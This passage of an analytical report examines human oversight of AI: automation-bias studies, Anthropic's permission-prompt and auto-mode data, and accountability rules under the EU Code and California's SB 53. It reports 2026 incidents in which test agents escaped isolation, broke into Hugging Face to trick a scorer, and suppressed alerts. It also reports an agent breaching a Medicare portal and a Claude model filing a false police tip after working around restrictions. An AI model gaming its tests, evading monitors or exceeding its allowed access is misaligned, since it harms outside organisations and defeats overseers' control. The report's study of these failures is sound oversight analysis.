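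Requiring participants to correct each figure they rejected led them to reject fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, though they didn't test this. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the correction requirement. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. An employer might therefore avoid choosing reviewers only from the staff who are keenest on the software.

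The break-even condition gives a strong reason to send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the organisation in the example can pick out 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions that contain 250 of the 500 errors, perhaps because two models disagree about them. Reviewers with the same abilities would correct 100 errors and create 15, leaving 415 in total. That is 75 fewer than when they checked everything, while reviewing a tenth as many decisions. The other 250 errors would get no review, so the organisation would still need to sample the remaining cases.

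There is little experimental evidence for dividing work in this way. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the combination could also do substantially worse.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Both requests are sensible, since people can hardly learn which outputs to distrust without knowing how earlier ones turned out. But the study didn't test either change, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

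### Whether governments owe people a human decision

Some arguments for human review don't depend on accuracy. Green doubts that reviewers catch errors, but accepts that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Many people also find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them. *Better Together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with avoiding bias and also with fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy. On this view, someone refused a disability benefit is entitled to an officer who listens and gives reasons, even if the software would have made slightly fewer mistakes.

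Experiments cannot refute this claim because it concerns how a government should treat people. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that Article 14 may reflect lawmakers' choice to tolerate some human error so that people keep decision-making power. A court or parliament could reasonably make that choice for prison sentences but not for sorting mail.

Accuracy data can still show how many errors the choice adds. If the reviewers in the example wrongly overturned 3% of correct decisions instead of 2%, they would leave 585 errors, 85 more than with no review. Some applicants would lose a benefit that the software had correctly awarded them. A government that values human judgement for its own sake should be willing to justify the additional errors to those applicants.

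The argument also requires officers to consider each case carefully. An officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds neither improves accuracy nor gives the applicant a person's considered judgement. Offering a human decision only on appeal would save officers' time, but Green points out that people would then have to seek help after the harm has occurred, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Some systems are unacceptable even with a conscientious reviewer. If a city shouldn't be tracking its residents with facial recognition at all, an officer who corrects every false match makes the tracking more accurate but doesn't justify it.

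## Coding agents: what happens when people must approve every action

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a computer, and a programmer who supervises one may have to judge hundreds of commands in a day. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated 50 mammograms each. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code, published data on what happens when users must approve these actions one at a time.

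### The permission prompt

Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, though it could read the project's files freely. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. The user sees the proposed command and can refuse it, approve it once or allow it from then on. This puts a human in the loop for most actions that could do harm.

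Coding agents ask for approval because they can do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In either case, someone who read the agent's command carefully could have refused it.

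Users rarely refuse an action. They approved 93% of prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The March post attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many, mostly harmless, actions.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence that they had tired of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For many users, therefore, the realistic alternative to an automated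 check was no check.

### The planted command

To measure how well people review these prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers with its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

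The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person is a weaker second safeguard than the overall rate suggests.

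Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work than in the study. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on each prompt. If people and the check performed as they did in the study, users would spend about 240 hours answering prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the command would have erased a hospital's records, but users would probably do more good by spending those hours on the few commands capable of such damage.

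The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly all along.

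The study counted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure false alarms. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate low enough for most people to tolerate. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, while the check in the later study missed 11% of planted commands. The sample is small and Anthropic has since changed the check, but real overreach may well be harder to recognise than a command that somebody chose because it was clearly dangerous.

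### How far the results apply

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer who could lose a week's work, or her employer's customer records, has more reason to read each prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to what happens in real jobs, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that much of it would probably remain there.

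Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and the automated check lets the agent work longer without interruption. The company reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use the check produce about 25% more finished code changes. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell whether most were of kinds Anthropic had built the check to block. An independent group could resolve much of this doubt by repeating the study with commands it chose itself.

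Anthropic's data from real sessions has different weaknesses. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Level 7 covers harm such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

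These percentages don't measure how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison between the two groups is also doubtful, since users choose how to run the agent. If they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if approval prevents some of it. The grading model may also have misjudged what some users wanted.

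### The new default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the automated check as an optional research preview. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had already chosen another setting could keep that setting. By late November, it was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. There was one exception: sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

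In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, which people also use for work other than programming. The published figures cover only Claude Code, where a programmer can often undo a bad edit. Sending an email can't be undone, so the case for the wider change needs separate evidence.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also approve an action that the check has blocked, and they or their employer can write rules that always require a prompt for certain commands. Asking only in these cases uses people's time better than asking about every action. However, if the check wrongly allows a dangerous action, the user usually has no chance to refuse it.

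Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. This advice is in tension with a study in which people caught about one dangerous command in seven. It makes sense if someone who chooses to review a few actions, knowing what they could destroy, reads more carefully than someone answering the sixtieth prompt of the day. That is plausible, and according to the March post, the check is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully. But the study measured how people respond to routine prompts, so it can't show how much better a deliberate review would be.

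### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving every action before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop).

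On this basis, Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The tester study later gave this argument some support, but Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if governments didn't impose such a rule.

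The evidence that experienced users are watching for danger is weaker. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even they interrupt fewer than 10% of turns, which could be reasonable if most turns need no correction. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

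Interrupting works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and the agent could delete a database within a few seconds. A user who has seen the agent succeed all week may also stop paying attention, as the NTSB concluded Vasquez had.

The agent can get a person involved by asking a question. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Yet according to Anthropic's November documentation, the new default encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them. A question such as "Do you mean the branches on the server too?" would have cleared up the earlier misunderstanding before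 any command needed blocking.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

Users can also have the agent write a plan before it changes any code. They reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the purpose of the work, and the user reads one document instead of fifty commands.

The 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Many users probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and those who ask for a plan have already chosen to be consulted. A plan can also omit the harmful detail. A user might approve "Remove outdated branches" without knowing which branches the agent would delete. Anthropic could test whether reviewing plans makes agents safer by planting dangerous steps in the plans, as it did with commands.

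Some users review only the finished work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it running until 5 a.m. By morning it had produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before adding them to the main project. Zhou could reject a bad change when he read it, but reviewing only the result cannot prevent harm that the agent does while it is running.

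The engineers Vorwerck interviewed seem to recognise this limit. Zhou goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare company Garner Health, doesn't let the automated check approve Slack messages or emails. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll and software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they may be more careful than most.

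### Who answers for an action that nobody approved

Suppose a programmer at a payroll company asks Claude Code to delete old test databases. One database has "test" in its name but contains live records. An automated check allows Claude Code to delete it without a person's approval, so 3,000 people are paid late.

If the programmer were using a personal plan, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) would make her responsible for "all Actions", a term that covers what the software does on her behalf. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater, so someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $120. The programmer would also have to cover Anthropic's costs if her use of the product led to a claim against the company.

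The consumer terms, which took effect ten months before Anthropic changed the default, also warn users not to rely on the agent's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. A user who never sees an action can't confirm it in advance, though she can still check the result afterwards.

The payroll company would more likely have a Team or Enterprise plan, which Anthropic's commercial terms cover. A July 2025 copy of those terms from the reseller Carahsoft leaves the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit Anthropic's liability for trial features to the lower of $1,000 and the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.

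These contracts divide the costs between Anthropic and its customers. They don't determine who at the payroll company must explain what happened, and the employees who were paid late never agreed to them. To assign accountability fairly, the company would have to look at what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The instruction, and the choice of mode if her employer left it to her | Why she didn't name the databases or check what they contained |
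| Administrator | The settings on every programmer's computer | Why the agent had access to live records |
| Head of engineering, as risk owner | Whether and how the company uses the agent | Why no rule required a person to approve deletions |
| Anthropic | The agent, the automated check and the default | Why the check allowed the deletion, and what the company knew about similar failures |

According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, administrators can ban particular commands, limit which websites the agent can reach and stop programmers from switching off permission checks. Programmers generally can't override these settings. Administrators can also turn the automated check off or impose it, as Garner Health did by making it the default for all 550 employees.

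The programmer may still deserve some blame for a vague instruction. In most of the failures Anthropic examined for its March post, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Naming each database in the request would have made that mistake less likely. But if she had no reason to think the agent could reach live records, her share of the blame is small.

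Under the old default, she would probably have approved the deletion, as most testers approved the dangerous commands. The company could then have blamed the deletion on her approval, and the administrator and the head of engineering might have had little to explain. A permission prompt used this way can create one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Removing the prompt makes that excuse harder to use, but the company still has to make someone else accountable, much as senior managers at British banks answer for decisions they never see.

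That person will need records. Anthropic logs every operation when the agent runs in its cloud service. A company whose programmers run the agent on their own computers has to set up its own monitoring, and if it wants an audit log of each request to the model, it must route the requests through a separate gateway. Without these, investigators may have to depend on the history files that Claude Code keeps on the programmer's computer.

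Anthropic's advice about responsibility changed with the default. In August 2026, its security page said users were responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. The November version says that users and their organisations configure the permissions. Configuring them well is more realistic than reading hundreds of prompts a day, but an administrator can neglect it without anyone noticing. A company that never opens the settings lets Anthropic decide which actions need a person's approval, while Anthropic's terms leave most of the cost of a mistake with the company.

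## Companies that build the most capable models, and their 2026 incidents

The companies that build the most capable models also run agents, including experimental ones they never release. A payroll company can restrict what Claude Code does on its programmers' computers, but only OpenAI controls the agents in OpenAI's own tests. If those agents break into another organisation's computers, that organisation has had no say in the safeguards. Such break-ins happened more than once in 2026. How each company had divided the work among its researchers, risk staff, executives and directors determined whether anyone noticed and who then had to act.

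### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

Besides its rules on high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning severe, large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. A provider can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the code's part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

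Under Commitment 8, a company defines who is responsible for these risks at every level, gives those people suitable resources and promotes a healthy risk culture. It must assign four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it fills the roles as follows.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
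| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board, above all three lines |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
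| Assurance | Telling the board whether all of this is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

"Oversight" in this table means that directors supervise managers. Human oversight of the models themselves falls mostly to the risk owners and their teams.

The Code makes the head of research a risk owner because she can stop a project, but she also has reasons to let it continue, so the executive in the second line can't run research or products. Banks want the people who provide effective challenge to be independent for the same reason. Uber ignored this problem when it made its head of operations responsible for safety.

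The resources have to include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a company with thousands of agents may need other models to monitor them.

The provisions on culture are weaker. The Code lists possible signs of a healthy risk culture, but only as examples. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about severe risks. A company could point to the easier ones, such as publishing its whistleblower policy, though EU whistleblower law applies to the company anyway.

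### Schuett's three lines and the case for internal auditors

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt the three lines model, with research and product teams as the first line. He argued that this would reveal risks nobody was covering and help directors supervise managers. Commitment 8 follows the same pattern.

Banks had used the "three lines of defence" model for years before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had given them a misplaced sense of security, partly because it blurred who was responsible for what. An AI company could repeat this mistake by appointing a chief risk officer whom researchers feel free to ignore.

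Most AI companies already have a first line, since someone must run research. The third line, internal audit, is the least familiar to them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what internal auditors could check, who would employ them, how often they would work and what information they would see. Internal auditors report directly to the board, so managers can't withhold an awkward finding from it.

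The paper divides audits into three levels. Model-level audits check claims about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. They are expensive, and their results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits check what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits check who can make which decisions, and how a warning reaches someone with the power to act on it. These are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest because companies rarely change their governance.

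In December 2025, AI companies focused mostly on models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provided assurance about a company's governance as a whole, though outside specialists did test particular abilities and safeguards. External checks also mostly excluded companies' own use of unreleased models.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team that combines an in-house head of audit with outside specialists. The head can see sensitive material and decide how much of it the specialists need. Auditors who can read logs and code can give better assurance, but each extra person with access is a security risk. Possible compromises include secure rooms and access that expires.

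Timing is harder because major models come out about every 110 days, according to the paper, so an annual audit could miss three of them. More frequent audits would take time from the staff who run the safeguards. The paper's ratings of cost and disruption are judgements based largely on auditing in other industries, so a company would have to find out for itself how much an audit slows its work. Schuett also warned in 2024 that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies whose founders are still in charge.

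### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how each company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The table compares the versions the companies published in spring 2025.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Internal teams, and outside experts on some questions |
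| Who decides on release? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can object? | Any employee, under the company's policy on raising concerns | Any employee, anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What does the board see? | Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors, learn of major safety decisions before the company proceeds |

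In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described the same roles for its advisory group and board committee. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. These reports give outsiders more to question.

OpenAI's arrangement makes clear who accepts the residual risk. The chief executive can release a model against his advisers' recommendation but then has to answer to the board. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also has to approve the decision, which is a stronger check if the officer is independent. In October 2024, the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Under the arrangement the Code offers as a model, an executive who ran research could own the risk but couldn't also be the independent monitor.

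An employee at either company can object to a release, but the objection delays it only if someone more senior agrees. Directors also depend heavily on what managers choose to report, and an internal auditor would reduce that dependence.

Both frameworks concentrate on a few large decisions about whether a model is ready. They are less useful to an employee who sees something odd during a test and has to decide that night whether to stop the test. The model that caused most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

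### What California requires under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own procedures, and how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

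The law lets the company choose its governance practices and doesn't require a risk committee, an independent risk officer or an internal auditor, so it is less specific than Commitment 8. But it is binding, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can violate the law by breaking its own framework or by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

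Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break into a company's computers without clearly triggering the duty to report.

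SB 53 lets employees who work on these risks raise concerns without going through their managers. The company must let them report anonymously, tell them each month what it has done about their report, and inform its officers and directors of such reports at least quarterly.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. Some tasks were impossible, so agents looked for another way to pass. They escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says it did not intend this.

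METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

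The following dates come from OpenAI.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
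| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service that they had already taken over | After another alert, responders took the service offline and tightened controls. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Escaped again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led investigators to the link with Hugging Face. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |

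Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. This was a failure of human oversight, since nobody who could have stopped the agents was watching them between 8 and 13 July.

The problem was different on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring tool worked, and on-call staff investigated its alert and understood that agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned. They had enough information to be worried, but they misjudged how serious it was.

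The failure that followed was mainly one of assigning responsibility. One team saw the message board in May, and the responders found it in June. Yet according to OpenAI, by early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had still not realised that it existed or what it meant. Each group dealt with its own part of the problem, and nobody seems to have had the job of combining what they knew and deciding whether the tests should continue.

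OpenAI's remedies support this reading. The company plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who has the right to pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Listing these as improvements suggests that it had not already settled them.

The most useful change is that the staff on duty are now expected to pause the activity if the monitors raise a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, the default was to let the test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

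The rule could still fail through approval fatigue if nearly every alert is harmless. It would help to record how often staff clear an alert, how long they take and whether later reviewers agree with them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company worked it out afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Agents can also tamper with monitoring. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

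### What the independent investigators could examine

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they would study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

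These terms gave outsiders much more access than they usually get, and the findings about the agents deserve considerable trust. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

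The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its employees did. For example, no outsider has published an assessment of why the on-call staff let the test continue or whether anyone could have overruled them. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, these are questions for a governance-level audit. OpenAI says its advisory group and the board's safety committee reviewed the investigation and the remedies, which at least gives directors a chance to ask these questions.

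### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims they violated its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face, that staff investigated earlier alerts and that, with hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response. California alleges that the company ignored warning signs, knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

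Much depends on what OpenAI's leaders knew. An executive who understood the alert and let the tests continue to save time would come much closer to what California describes than an on-call employee who misread it. The public record shows the employee's mistake but not that any executive made such a choice. Leaders could still be responsible, like Thompson's oil executive, if they didn't foresee this particular attack but should have known that capable agents with weak safeguards might try to escape.

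The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it disclosed only 27 to the public. If the figures are right and measure the same thing, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents. The figures may not be comparable, since a minor escape inside a test might count in one list but not in the other. A court can ask for both lists to check this.

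OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and its stronger safeguards. These efforts count in its favour. But the fact that other companies face the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI dealt with it properly.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Counting every misleading statement or every affected customer instead could make it far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalty.

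The lawsuit makes OpenAI answer to what Bovens calls a forum, but as in Uber's case, only the company has to answer. The state doesn't name any executive as a defendant.

### The June breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

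Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. The breach happened early on 19 June, local time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

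For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of oversight. For the next 29 days, its security staff knew but the agency did not, which was a failure of responsibility. Someone at OpenAI should have been responsible for warning the victim by a set deadline.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited to tell the Australian agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account, but it later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A hasty warning can be wrong, but Services Australia couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and a criminal might have found it in the meantime.

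The EU's Code offers a way to handle this by requiring companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, state what they don't yet know, and send updates at least every four weeks. A five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email.

Even if the Code had applied to this incident, it might not have helped Australia. Commitment 9 covers companies' reports to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but it doesn't tell companies to warn the victim. The reporting period also starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its agents closely. OpenAI could disclose the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering its role and still be more than a week late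 from the victim's point of view.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A named contact at each organisation and a phone call could have shortened the delay considerably.

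Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI had to explain itself publicly, but only after the victim had gone twelve weeks without knowing about the breach.

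### The false police tip

In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

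In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

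This was mainly a failure of oversight. Nobody stopped the tip before it reached the police, and nobody at Anthropic caught it soon afterwards. A person watching for dangerous commands might not have stopped it, because filling in a web form looks harmless. But the harm depends on what the form is for, and a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

Removing live internet access is a better remedy than asking someone to check every form. It prevents this kind of mistake even when the reviewer is tired or absent, although some tests will become less realistic. Anthropic would still need to make someone responsible for telling an outside organisation when something does go wrong, with a deadline in days.

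Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems within days, but Services Australia and the Philadelphia police depended on the developers to tell them what had happened. Hugging Face has its own security specialists, but most organisations that an agent might disturb are probably more like the police department, and they can't hold a developer to account for an incident they don't know about.

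### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In each of these cases, an employee who noticed a problem early and kept raising it could have helped. The Code lists open challenge to decisions among the signs of a healthy risk culture. In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how well companies protect people who challenge them.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

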